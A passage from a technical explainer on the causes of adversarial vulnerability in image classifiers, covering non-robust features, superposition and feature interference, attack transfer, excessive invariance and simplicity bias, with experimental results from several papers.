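In the other experiment, the fragile patterns are the only evidence in the training data that helps a network classify ordinary images. Ilyas and colleagues attacked every CIFAR-10 training image with 100 steps of PGD against a standard network, again with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, aiming for a wrong class chosen beforehand. The network might then classify a picture as "cat" although it still looked like a dog. They relabelled each image with its target class, in this case "cat", trained a new network from scratch on the relabelled images, and tested it on ordinary images with the correct labels.

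This training set makes no sense to a person, yet the new network got 63.3% right. If the perturbations were meaningless quirks of the attacked network, the new network should have done no better than the 10% expected from guessing.

In that version they picked the wrong classes at random, so an attack might have added a little visible evidence for the new class, and the network could have learned from that. They therefore ran another version in which each class was always relabelled as the next one on the list, so every dog was labelled "frog" and every frog "horse". A network that learned from the visible animals would now call an ordinary dog "frog". The new network still got 43.7% of ordinary images right, and gave the shifted label on only 16.2%.

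They also made the shifted-label images by attacking an adversarially trained network. Small perturbations rarely change such a network's answer, so the attack adds little fragile evidence for the new label. A network trained on these images therefore learned to link the visible animals to the shifted labels. On ordinary images, it gave the correct label 5.8% of the time and the shifted label 65.5% of the time.

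Crawford and colleagues repeated both versions on CIFAR-10. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) ran the random version on five sets of medical images, with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, and their classifiers did better than chance on all five. The table gives accuracy on ordinary test images and includes two of the medical sets.

| Source | Pictures | Random wrong label | Next class's label | Guessing |
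|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 63.3% | 43.7% | 10% |
| Ilyas and colleagues | ImageNet, nine groups of classes | 87.9% | 64.4% | 11% |
| Crawford and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 62.0% | 33.4% | 10% |
| Mouton and colleagues | tissue samples | 59.2% | not tested | 11% |
| Mouton and colleagues | chest X-rays for pneumonia | 81.6% | not tested | 50% |

In the ImageNet subset, 118 of the 203 original classes are dogs, so the CIFAR-10 figures are easier to interpret. The newer tests don't extend the result to large models either. Mouton and colleagues used convolutional networks and images of 32 by 32 pixels. They expect similar results for vision transformers and larger images but haven't tested them.

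The version with shifted labels provides the stronger evidence, because the network learned the fragile patterns even though the visible animals were enough to predict the training labels. Neither version measures how much an ordinary network relies on these patterns.

Mouton and colleagues compare standard with adversarial training to estimate roughly how much fragile patterns contribute to accuracy. Adversarial training lowered accuracy by 2 to 12 percentage points depending on the image set, for example from 88.6% to 76.1% on the tissue samples. If adversarial training removes fragile patterns, they contribute about that much, though the training may also lower accuracy in other ways. On images degraded by blur, noise, compression and the like, adversarial training gave higher accuracy than standard training on four of the five sets. Accuracy on the degraded tissue samples was 24.9% after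 standard training and 45.8% after adversarial training, which suggests that fragile patterns are unreliable even without an attack.

### Two ways of measuring distance

Ilyas and colleagues also worked out a case in which they could calculate everything. The data form two Gaussian clouds of points, one for each class, with centres at μ and −μ and the same spread, which the covariance matrix Σ describes. The natural distance of a point x from a centre takes the spread into account:

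$$d(x,\mu)^2=(x-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)$$

If the measurements vary independently, the data's measure of distance is found by dividing each difference by that measurement's standard deviation, then squaring and adding the results. The attacker's limit is set in Euclidean length, so a change within that limit can still be large by the data's measure. This mismatch provably causes the classifier's vulnerability. For a given total variance, the vulnerability is smallest when the data vary equally in all directions.

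Suppose a classifier uses two measurements to tell cats from dogs. The first averages 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages 0.1 for cats and −0.1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The second measurement separates the classes better, because its class averages are four standard deviations apart and the first measurement's are only two apart. The most accurate classifier gives the first a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 40, and it gets 98.7% of cases right. But a change of 0.2 moves the second measurement from a typical cat's value to a typical dog's, and an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.2 can cut this classifier's accuracy to about 9%. A classifier that uses only the first measurement gets 84.1% right without an attack and 78.8% with an attack of the same size.

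Dropping the low-variance direction here lowers accuracy by almost 15 points. This view therefore differs from boundary tilting, in which a classifier could drop that direction without losing accuracy.

In a slightly simplified version of the problem, Ilyas and colleagues prove that adversarial training with a small budget finds the correct centres but overestimates the spread, and more so as the budget grows. If it estimated the variance of the second measurement as 0.1 instead of the true 0.0025, the weight would fall from 40 to 1. Robustness need not reduce accuracy, though. They describe a similar problem in which one classifier is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, but standard training produces a fragile one.

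Simple models like this can mislead. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) shows that a classifier for two Gaussian clouds can reach perfect accuracy on ordinary data after training on data that an arbitrarily strong attacker has altered, even if almost all of the altered data is in effect mislabelled. This does not happen with CIFAR-10.

### Why attacks transfer

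If fragile patterns are properties of the images and not of one network, separately trained networks will probably learn many of the same ones, and a perturbation that reverses those patterns should fool all of these networks. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the shifted-label images they had made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from these images. Five designs is a small sample, but the relation also held when the researchers counted only attacks that produced the intended wrong label.

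Proponents of this view accept that adversarial examples can have other causes, since Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed perturbations that neither transfer to other networks nor carry any pattern a network can learn from. To see how often ordinary attacks are of this sort, Crawford and colleagues attacked one CIFAR-10 network and tested the results on four others of the same design, trained from different random starting points. At a perturbation budget of 1/255, 64% of the successful attacks hardly affected the other four, changing their average output by less than a tenth of the usual difference between the two classes. At 8/255, only 0.2% did. Shared patterns therefore seem to explain strong attacks on standard networks much better than weak attacks.

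Tests on larger images give this view some support. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) reports transfer tests on a selection of 36 designs trained on ImageNet, including vision transformers. The table shows the target networks' accuracy under attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255.

| Attack computed on | Adversarially trained targets | Standard targets |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained networks | 13.2% | 26.6% |
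| Standard networks | 48.1% | 32.9% |

If transfer depends on shared patterns, it makes sense that attacks made on robust networks transfer to standard networks better than the reverse. An attack on a robust network has to disturb robust patterns, which standard networks presumably use too, while an attack on a standard network can succeed by disturbing only fragile patterns, which robust networks mostly don't use.

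The figures probably overstate the effect. They include images that the target networks may have misclassified without any attack, and Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, warn that a budget of 16/255 can lower accuracy by degrading the image. When they used a budget of 4/255 and only images that every network had classified correctly, attacks still transferred between robust classifiers of different designs, but transfer was weak between a robust and a standard network of the same design. Transfer therefore seems to depend more on what the networks have learned than on their design.

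### What the patterns are

The experiments show that fragile patterns exist but don't identify any. The definition of a pattern allows any function of the pixels, and it leaves open how a network with a limited number of internal units represents so many patterns, or whether fragile and robust ones share the same units. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, found that attacks on a classifier's internal representations succeed as often as attacks on the image but don't transfer to other classifiers. So even if two networks learn the same patterns, they may encode them differently.

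The definition also ties usefulness to class labels, which some vulnerable networks never see in training. *Robustness Tokens* (2025) reports that DINOv2, a large vision model trained on unlabelled pictures, is extremely vulnerable to small perturbations that scramble its description of an image. The view could cover this case if "useful" meant useful for whatever task the network trains on, but the relabelling experiments don't test that.

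The view also doesn't explain why perturbations look like noise. If an attack adds real evidence for "cat" to a picture of a dog, we might expect that evidence to look like part of a cat. People's blindness to these patterns would explain why nobody recognises them, but not why they look like static rather than, say, faint stripes. The Gaussian model gives the same partial answer as boundary tilting, because its most accurate classifier also relies heavily on directions in which the data vary little. But that result covers only a linear classifier and two clouds of points, and a deep network could combine its pixels in many other ways.

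## The view that internal features interfere with one another

A classifier often has to represent more properties of a picture than it has internal units. ResNet-18, a small standard network, computes its 1,000 ImageNet scores from 512 numbers, and its earlier layers must also represent curves, textures and parts of objects. Researchers who study the insides of networks think that features therefore share units, which they call superposition. Features that share units interfere slightly with one another, and an attacker may be able to combine many of these small interferences to cause a wrong answer.

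The fragile-pattern view concerns the evidence a network uses. This one concerns how the network encodes that evidence, and it locates the weakness there.

### Why overlapping directions usually work

An internal feature is a direction in a layer's activations. A layer with 512 units can have at most 512 directions that are all perpendicular to one another, but far more that are almost perpendicular. The overlap between two directions of length 1 can be measured by their dot product, which is 0 if they are perpendicular, 1 if they are the same and −1 if they are opposite. Two random directions in 512 dimensions typically overlap by only about 0.04.

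The layer's activations h are the sum of the directions v of its active features, each multiplied by that feature's strength a. To read feature j, the next layer projects h onto the direction of j. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the result as

$$v_j^{\top}h = a_j + \sum_{i\neq j} a_i\,(v_j^{\top}v_i)$$

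The first term is the true strength of feature j. The sum is the interference from the other active features, and it is small as long as there are few of them.

A network can limit interference even when it represents five features as directions in a plane, spaced 72° apart. Each direction overlaps with its two neighbours by 0.31 and with the other two by −0.81. If one feature is active with strength 1, its neighbours falsely read 0.31 and the others read −0.81. If the network subtracts 0.31 from every reading and then applies a ReLU, which turns negative values into zero, all the false readings become zero. The active feature still reads 0.69, which a later layer can scale back up. But if both neighbours of an inactive feature are active, that feature reads 0.62, and 0.31 remains after the subtraction.

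*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that networks do learn such arrangements. The paper describes very small networks trained to compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then recover the list. With five features and two numbers, a network kept only the two most important features when all five were usually active, but stored more of them in overlapping directions when each was rarely active. Features in photographs are probably also rarely active, since a picture of a dog seldom contains a steering wheel or a trumpet.

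### How an attacker can use the overlaps

An attacker can activate features in combinations that ordinary pictures never produce. Suppose a target feature overlaps by 0.05 with each of 100 others, and the attacker can push any feature by at most 0.1. Pushing the target alone adds 0.1 to its reading. Pushing the other 100 as well adds 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5, for a total of 0.6. On an ordinary picture, perhaps three of the 100 are active at strength 1, which adds 0.15, and the network can remove that by subtracting 0.2 from the reading. The same subtraction only reduces the attacker's total to 0.4.

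If some overlaps are negative, the attacker pushes those features down. On ordinary pictures, positive and negative overlaps partly cancel.

This is the argument that many tiny changes add up, applied to internal features instead of pixels, and it depends just as much on how we measure the budget. Pushing all 101 features by 0.1 makes a change of Euclidean length about 1. An attacker limited only by that length could add 1 by pushing the target alone, or 1.12 by pushing the best mixture of all 101. Interference therefore matters much more when something limits how far the attacker can push each feature. In a real network, that limit depends on how strongly small pixel changes move each feature, which nobody chooses directly.

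An attacker can exploit interference at more than one layer of a deep network. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, point out that false activations in one layer become inputs to the next, where they can interfere again. They also suggest that perturbations look like static because the features that overlap with "cat" may have nothing to do with cats, so a perturbation that pushes all of them at once resembles nothing in particular. This explanation is plausible and would answer a question that the fragile-pattern view leaves open, but they don't test it.

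### Changing the amount of superposition in small models

Elhage and colleagues attacked their small networks with perturbations a tenth as long as the average input. As the networks began to store features in overlapping directions, known as superposition, their vulnerability more than tripled, and it closely followed the number of features stored per dimension. They note that more training data may not help, because overlapping directions can be the best solution even with unlimited data.

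Gorton and Lewis extended this work with models that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions. They controlled superposition by varying how often features were active. A model overlaps feature directions little when every feature is always active, and stores more features in overlapping directions as features become rarer. They trained 30 models, from one in which every feature was active in every example to one in which each was active a tenth of the time. They counted the stored features by summing the squares of all the weights, because a stored feature has a direction of length about 1 and a dropped one has a length near 0. A total of 60, for example, means three features per dimension.

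The models with more features per dimension were easier to attack, except that vulnerability dipped where they arranged their features in opposite pairs.

Making features rarer also changes the examples used to test the attack. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should hide the effect rather than create it, because fewer active features leave the attack fewer active ReLUs to work through.

Elhage and colleagues also tested the reverse, whether adversarial training reduces superposition. They trained models on an equal mixture of ordinary and attacked examples. When features were equally rare, these models stored fewer features per dimension than standard ones. In one pair of models they examined closely, the average interference between features was about twice as large in the standard model. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, reproduced the reduction in similar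 models and attributed it to adversarial training dropping fragile features, which leaves fewer to store. To eliminate superposition completely, however, Elhage and colleagues had to train with perturbations 80% as long as the input.

The adversarially trained models were often more robust than one would expect from their number of features per dimension. Gorton and Lewis conjecture that some arrangements of feature directions are more robust than others, even with the same number of features.

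These results are good evidence of cause and effect within the small models. But those models copy their input rather than classify it, and an attack on them succeeds by making the copy worse. The results are therefore much weaker evidence about why an image classifier would label a photograph of a dog "butterfly".

### What sparse autoencoders can measure in a real network

Nobody has a list of the internal features in a real image classifier, so nobody can count them directly. Gorton and Lewis used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that tries to rebuild a layer's activations from a few items in a long list of learned directions. In the standard version, which Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) describe in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, the autoencoder turns the activations x into a longer list of strengths z, then adds up the learned directions d in those proportions:

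$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx+b),\qquad x'=\sum_i z_i\,d_i$$

Training minimises the squared difference between x and x′ plus a penalty on the sum of the strengths. The penalty pushes most of the strengths to zero. If the layer holds many rarely active features in overlapping directions, the learned directions should be close to those features' directions.

In their main comparison, Gorton and Lewis used a version of the autoencoder that keeps only the 8, 16 or 32 largest strengths. They applied it to four ResNet-18 networks for ImageNet, one with standard training and three trained against attacks with ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 5. (A budget of 3, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour picture, changes each value by about two grey levels.) For any given number of strengths kept, the autoencoder rebuilt the more robust networks' activations more accurately.

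They take this lower error as a sign of less superposition. A layer with more superposition has more features to learn, and more of them are active on each picture, so a short list of feature strengths leaves more out. They could not think of any other change in a network that would lower the error.

The error could also fall without any reduction in overlap. A network with half as many features in half as many dimensions would have just as much overlap, but fewer features would be active on each picture, so the same short list would cover more of them. Gorton and Lewis rescaled the activations to a common mean and spread before the comparison, which doesn't rule this out. Researchers also disagree on how to read the error. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) takes a low error with few active strengths as a sign of more superposition,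 on the grounds that it shows the data are built from rarely active features. The error can fall because features overlap less or because fewer are active at once, so it is only a proxy for superposition.

Bereska and colleagues used autoencoders in a different way and got a mixed result. They calculated each learned direction's share p of the total activation and converted the shares into an effective number of features:

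$$F=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big)$$

Four directions with equal shares count as 4 features. If one has 97% and the other three have 1% each, they count as about 1.2. Dividing this count, F, by the number of units gives a measure of superposition.

By this measure, adversarial training sometimes increased superposition. The effective number of features rose by up to 100% on tasks with two classes, but fell by up to 60% on tasks with ten. Wider networks tended to gain features, while narrow ones tended to lose them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost features and the later ones gained many. Gorton and Lewis's ResNet-18 result could still fit this pattern, since sorting images into 1,000 classes is hard for a small network. But if a network can become more robust while its superposition increases, reducing superposition can't be the only way to make a network robust.

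Gorton and Lewis also counted how many learned directions attacked pictures activate, this time with an autoencoder that doesn't fix the number. In the last stage of the network, ordinary pictures activated 126 on average, PGD attacks 351, and the one-step gradient-sign attack only 128. We would expect the increase under PGD if attacks work by pushing many features at once, but it might also occur if the autoencoder, which learned from ordinary pictures, needs more directions to rebuild any unusual activation.

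The main gap is that the researchers could not reduce superposition in a real network to test whether attacks became harder. They could only vary robustness and measure their proxy for superposition.

### Predicting the attack from the overlaps

Stevinson and colleagues built a small classifier for which they could calculate the best attack. Its input is a list of numbers, each of which is evidence for one class, and the correct answer is the class with the most total evidence. The network compresses this list into fewer dimensions than there are classes, then computes a score for each class. Because the rule for the correct answer is known, the researchers could check after every attack that the true class hadn't changed.

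Let W be the matrix that squeezes the input and w the direction from which the network reads each class. To move the answer from class s to class t within an ℓ2 budget, the best perturbation is

$$\delta \;\propto\; W^{\top}(w_t-w_s)$$

In the trained networks, each class's evidence enters the squeezed layer along roughly the same direction that the network uses to read out that class. The attacker should therefore change each class's evidence in proportion to the overlap between that class's direction and the difference between the target and source classes' directions.

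Three classes in a plane could have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, −0.71). To move the answer from class 1 to class 2, the attacker should change the three classes' evidence in the proportions −1, +1 and −1.41. The largest change is to class 3, which is neither the right answer nor the attacker's target. Lowering its evidence helps because its direction overlaps positively with class 1 and negatively with class 2. If class 3 pointed along (0.71, 0.71) instead, it would overlap equally with both, and the attacker should leave its evidence unchanged. Someone who saw only the list of changes would struggle to understand either attack.

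The researchers compared the perturbations PGD found with those given by the formula, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 with 30 classes in 10 dimensions, and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions. For random directions, it was 0.

The agreement between PGD and the formula shows that we can predict the attack from the arrangement of the directions, but not that the overlaps make the network vulnerable. The network is linear, so PGD should end up close to the formula's answer whether or not the directions overlap.

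Another of their experiments gives better evidence for that. They kept the number of dimensions fixed and added classes, so that the directions had to overlap more. The table shows robust accuracy with a budget of 0.2.

| Classes per dimension | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network with 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Network with 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

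When there were as many dimensions as classes, the networks learned perpendicular directions, and 1,000 attempts to find adversarial examples all failed. Any change that altered the network's answer also altered the correct answer.

### Why attacks might transfer

The formula depends only on the overlaps between directions, which don't change when all the directions are rotated together, so two networks whose arrangements differ only by a rotation have the same best attack. Stevinson and colleagues reasoned that attacks should transfer between networks to the extent that their arrangements match, and that the data determine how closely they match. Features that are often active together interfere most, so training should push their directions apart.

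They trained networks from different random starting points on three kinds of data. When classes were active independently, the networks arranged their directions in unrelated ways, and 5% of attacks transferred. When classes were active in pairs, 33% transferred. When each class tended to be active with its neighbours in a fixed circular order, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred.

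This explanation of transfer competes with the one from the fragile-pattern view, although the two are compatible. In both, networks become vulnerable to the same perturbations because they learn from similar data. In the fragile-pattern view, this is because the networks learn the same patterns, while in the interference view it is because they pack patterns together in the same way.

### Vision transformers with a narrowed layer

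Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers on small photographs. They inserted a narrow layer just before the class scores to force the class directions to overlap. For CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the layer had between two and ten dimensions.

The prediction concerns classes that an attack isn't aimed at. In one example, an attack that made a network label a truck as a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". For each attack, the researchers measured how much the perturbation raised or lowered every other class's score, and correlated these changes with the ones predicted from the overlaps between the class directions. They left out the original class and the new one, since any successful attack changes those two scores in the expected way.

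| Narrowed layer's width, relative to the number of classes | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, CIFAR-10 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| Correlation, CIFAR-100 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Correlation, Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 57.6% | 78.2% | 87.5% | 89.1% |
| Robust accuracy, CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ budget 2/255 | 11.5% | 12.9% | 13.4% | 13.8% |

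The match is close when the layer is very narrow and weakens as the layer widens. The narrowness itself explains some of the close match, because with only two dimensions for ten scores, an attack that moves the activations from "truck" towards "car" largely determines how the other eight scores change.

The narrowest transformer is also a poor classifier, which might make its attacks unusual. But a ResNet-50 with the same kind of layer was at least 94.5% accurate on CIFAR-10 at every width, and its correlation still fell from 0.80 to 0.33.

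Networks can also end up with few effective dimensions without a narrow layer. Weight decay, a common training penalty that keeps weights small, had this effect. When a weak penalty was made twenty times stronger, the number of dimensions that accounted for 95% of the variation in the transformer's activations fell from 29 to six, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

The bottom row of the table fits the view least well. Widening the layer reduced the average overlap between class directions on CIFAR-10 from 0.61 to 0.12, yet robust accuracy hardly changed. If these overlaps were the main weakness, the wider network should have been harder to fool. Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to argue that the vulnerability doesn't come from a general loss of capacity, because accuracy on blurred and noisy pictures did rise with width. That is a fair point, but removing most of the overlap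 in this layer still gave almost no protection. Interference in earlier layers could explain this, and so could a cause unrelated to superposition.

Shared overlaps between class directions also can't explain transfer between networks that arrange their classes differently. Transformers trained only on CIFAR-10 arranged their classes similarly each time. But when training started from a transformer already trained on millions of other photographs, the classes ended up evenly spaced and in a different order each time. Accuracy was then close to 100%, so no classes were especially easy to confuse.

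### The main cause, or one cause among several?

Gorton and Lewis think superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. They argue that it could explain every related phenomenon they know of, including why networks lose accuracy in adversarial training. On their account, a network with less superposition has room for fewer features. They also apply the argument to Ilyas and colleagues' finding that networks can learn from attacked, relabelled pictures. Elhage and colleagues sketched much of this argument in 2022 but were reluctant to endorse it because there were good explanations that didn't involve superposition.

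Stevinson and colleagues make the weaker claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. An attack exploits whichever weakness needs the smallest perturbation. They think this may be interference in networks with too few dimensions to represent each feature separately, and something else in other networks.

The evidence supports the weaker claim. Classifier A, the linear classifier with 10,000 small weights, computes a single number, so it has no second internal feature to interfere with the first. A change of 8/255 per pixel still reverses its answer. To establish the stronger claim for photographs, researchers would have to reduce superposition throughout a real network without changing its training data or accuracy, and find that the network had become much harder to fool.

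## The view that classifiers decide on too little of the image

The three views so far explain why a classifier reacts to changes that people ignore. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018), Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues look at the opposite failure, in which a classifier ignores changes that people would react to. They trace it to narrow learning, in which a network learns to use little beyond a few patterns that predict the label well. They consider this a major cause of adversarial vulnerability in general.

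### Why training stops at a few patterns

Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class. When that probability is 50%, raising the correct class's score by 0.01 lowers the loss by about 0.005. When it is 99%, the same rise lowers the loss by only about 0.0001. So if one pattern already brings the probability to 99%, an equally informative second pattern can hardly lower the loss further, and training barely adjusts the weights that would detect it. The loss never quite reaches zero, but the network can keep lowering it just by enlarging the weights on the pattern it already uses.

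Jacobsen and colleagues express this in terms of information:

$$I(y;x)=I(y;z_s)+I(y;z_n\mid z_s)$$

The left side is the information that the image x contains about its label y. The first term on the right is the part that the class scores z_s capture. The second is what the rest of the image, z_n, adds once the scores are known. With ten equally common classes, a label carries about 3.3 bits of information. If the scores supply all 3.3 bits, the second term is zero, even if z_n alone could identify the class. Training on cross-entropy raises only the first term, so the loss is the same whether or not the scores also use this redundant evidence.

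The loss is probably not the whole explanation. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found that networks relied less on misleading cues when training adjusted their weights in larger steps, and step size is set separately from the loss. They link the effect to training images in which the cue points to the wrong class, such as a cow photographed on sand. With large steps, the network makes confident mistakes on these images, and these mistakes seem important for learning to use better evidence.

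### Changing the picture without changing the scores

An ordinary network discards information at many layers, so it is hard to tell what its class scores leave out. Jacobsen and colleagues therefore built an invertible network, which turns an image's pixel values into an equally long list of numbers and can turn any such list back into an image. For ImageNet, 1,000 of these numbers are the class scores, and the classifier ignores the rest. The network had an error rate of 29.5%, about the same as a ResNet-18.

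They then took the scores from one picture and the ignored numbers from another, and ran the network backwards. The resulting image had exactly the same scores as the first picture but looked like the second, both for handwritten digits and for ImageNet, apart from some coloured blotches on ImageNet. They call an image an invariance-based adversarial example when its true class has changed but the classifier's output has not.

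This striking result isn't clear evidence of narrow learning. Suppose the scores come from a butterfly photograph and the ignored numbers from a dog photograph. The new image looks like a dog but is classified as a butterfly. It can be seen as a butterfly photograph whose class changed without changing the answer, or as a dog photograph that kept its class while the answer changed, which is what happens in an ordinary adversarial example. Jacobsen and colleagues make this point themselves and describe the two failures as complementary. They also got the same result on a standard ResNet by adjusting the pixels of one picture until its scores matched another's, which is a targeted attack with no limit on the size of the change.

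A classifier can also have this weakness while using nearly all the evidence. In the two concentric spheres problem, Jacobsen and colleagues describe a classifier that ignores a single coordinate and uses all the others. It can classify every test point correctly, yet its answer stays the same when a point moves along the ignored coordinate from the inner sphere to the outer one.

A further test on digits shows more directly how much evidence goes unused. A second classifier, trained only on the numbers that the first one ignored, had an error rate of 0.34%, against 0.39% for the scores themselves. Jacobsen and colleagues then trained the network to also make this second classifier fail. The second classifier's error rate rose to 27.7%, while that of the scores was 0.38%. Swapping the ignored numbers now changed the style of a digit but not which digit it was. So a network can put more of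 the evidence into its scores without losing accuracy, although ordinary training doesn't make it do so.

### How few pixels are enough

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, asked how much of a picture a network needs to classify it confidently. Their search replaces one pixel at a time with the average colour, choosing the pixel whose removal lowers the network's confidence least. Once every pixel is masked, it restores them in reverse order until the confidence passes a threshold. A CIFAR-10 picture has 1,024 pixels, so ranking them all takes about 525,000 runs of the network. An ImageNet picture would take about 4 billion, so the search there uses the gradient to mask 100 pixels at a time.

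On CIFAR-10, three networks needed on average only 2.2 to 2.5% of the pixels, or 22 to 26 of them, to classify an image with 99% confidence. On ImageNet, the network Inception v3 needed 9.1% of the pixels for 90% confidence, and many of those lay near the image's border. The pixels traced the plate and the table in an image of a pizza, included bamboo in one of a giant panda, and were in the sky in one of a traffic light.

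Four people tried to name the object in 100 CIFAR-10 pictures reduced in this way. They got 19.2% right with 5% of the pixels, 40.0% with 30%, and 68.2% with half. People get about 94% right on whole pictures, and guessing would give 10%.

Carter and colleagues also trained new networks on the reduced pictures, keeping 5% of the pixels on CIFAR-10 and 10% on ImageNet. As a control, they kept the same number of randomly chosen pixels. The table gives accuracy for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and Inception v3 on ImageNet.

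| Trained on | Tested on | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pictures | whole pictures | 95.2% | 77.2% |
| Whole pictures | selected pixels | 94.8% | 73.9% |
| Whole pictures | random pixels | 10.1% | 0.8% |
| Selected pixels | selected pixels | 95.0% | 71.4% |
| Random pixels | random pixels | 51.3% | 64.5% |

They conclude that the selected pixels contain real statistical evidence about the class, which a network can learn and use on new pictures. The fourth row supports this less strongly than it seems to. The search chose the pixels that best supported the first network's answer, which was right about 95% of the time on CIFAR-10, so the positions of the remaining pixels may reveal the correct class whatever their colours. Random pixels can't reveal the class this way, and networks trained on them still did far better than guessing, so scattered pixels do contain a lot of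 evidence, even if people can't use it.

The search may also exploit a network's quirks, much as a sparse attack does. It keeps a subset of pixels that suits a particular network, out of a huge number of possible subsets. The CIFAR-10 networks were slightly more confident on these subsets than on whole pictures. A second ResNet-18, trained from a different random start, correctly classified only 25.8% of the first one's subsets.

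The larger difficulty is that a subset can be sufficient without being necessary. Suppose each of ten separate patches in a photograph is enough for the answer "dog". The search would find one of them, but an attacker who covered that patch would not change the answer, because the other nine would remain. This classifier has spare evidence, so it does not rely too heavily on any one patch. Carter and colleagues' method can search the remaining pixels for more subsets, but on CIFAR-10 they searched for only one per picture.

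Some evidence links needing more pixels to better performance. Each network needed larger subsets of pixels for its correct answers than for its wrong ones. Randomly dropping a fifth of the pixels in training and testing also made the subsets larger. It lowered the ResNet-18's accuracy on ordinary pictures by one percentage point but raised it from 75.1% to 80.4% on pictures degraded by blur, noise and similar corruptions.

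### A preference for simple patterns

If a few patterns are enough to classify the images, training still determines which ones the network uses. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) argue in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* that networks learn to use the simplest. They count a pattern as simpler if the boundary separating the classes needs fewer straight pieces. If all cats have positive values of some measurement and all dogs have negative ones, a single cut separates them. If cats and dogs alternate in five bands along the scale, separating them takes four cuts.

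They built artificial data with 50 measurements, one of the simple kind and 49 of the five-band kind. Any one of them was enough to classify every example correctly. To find out which measurements the trained networks used, they scrambled some of them, replacing their values with values drawn at random from other examples. Scrambling the simple measurement reduced the networks to guessing, while scrambling all 49 others made no difference. A network could still learn the five-band measurements well when the simple one was missing.

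Networks behaved the same way on images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle. A 0 always appeared with a car and a 1 with a truck. Four standard designs, including ResNet-50, relied on the digit alone, although GoogLeNet could distinguish cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when given only the vehicle photographs. In another artificial dataset, the simple feature predicted the correct label 95% of the time, while the complex features always did. The networks still used the simple feature and misclassified about 5% of new examples.

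Shah and colleagues use this to connect reliance on few features with vulnerability to small perturbations. Suppose a picture contains 25 measurements, each +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog. If a classifier uses only one of them, an attacker can change its answer by moving that measurement by 1. If it adds up all 25, the smallest change that works moves each of them by 1, which has an ℓ2 size of 5, the square root of 25. In the experiment with digits and vehicles, 99.3% of the ℓ2 size of a universal perturbation was on the digit.

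They found that averaging several networks or using adversarial training didn't make the networks use the complex patterns, but they only conjecture that these results hold beyond data like theirs. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that researchers have mostly demonstrated this bias on partly artificial pictures because nobody has a general definition of a pattern in photographs. Every training picture in such data fits both the simple rule and the complex one, so the pictures contain no information about which rule the researchers intended.

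### Few pixels or few kinds of evidence

In real photographs, the simple pattern is often a background or a texture. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argue that many failures of deep learning are symptoms of one problem, which they call shortcut learning. A shortcut is a rule that works on the usual test pictures but fails when conditions change. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) mentions earlier work in which networks gave the same object different labels in different surroundings. Carter and colleagues mention a cancer classifier that relied on rulers, which appeared in pictures where a dermatologist already suspected cancer.

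Texture is the best-known shortcut. In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed standard networks pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. The networks classified a cat with elephant skin as an elephant, while people still saw a cat. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) describes related work in which Jo and Bengio filtered the training pictures to change their surface statistics, which made the networks much less accurate on test pictures.

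A classifier that uses only texture relies on one kind of evidence, but that evidence may be spread across the whole image. Its attribution map could then be almost even, like classifier A's, and changing ten pixels might have no effect. A search for decisive pixels would therefore miss the reliance on texture, but replacing the texture throughout the image would reveal it.

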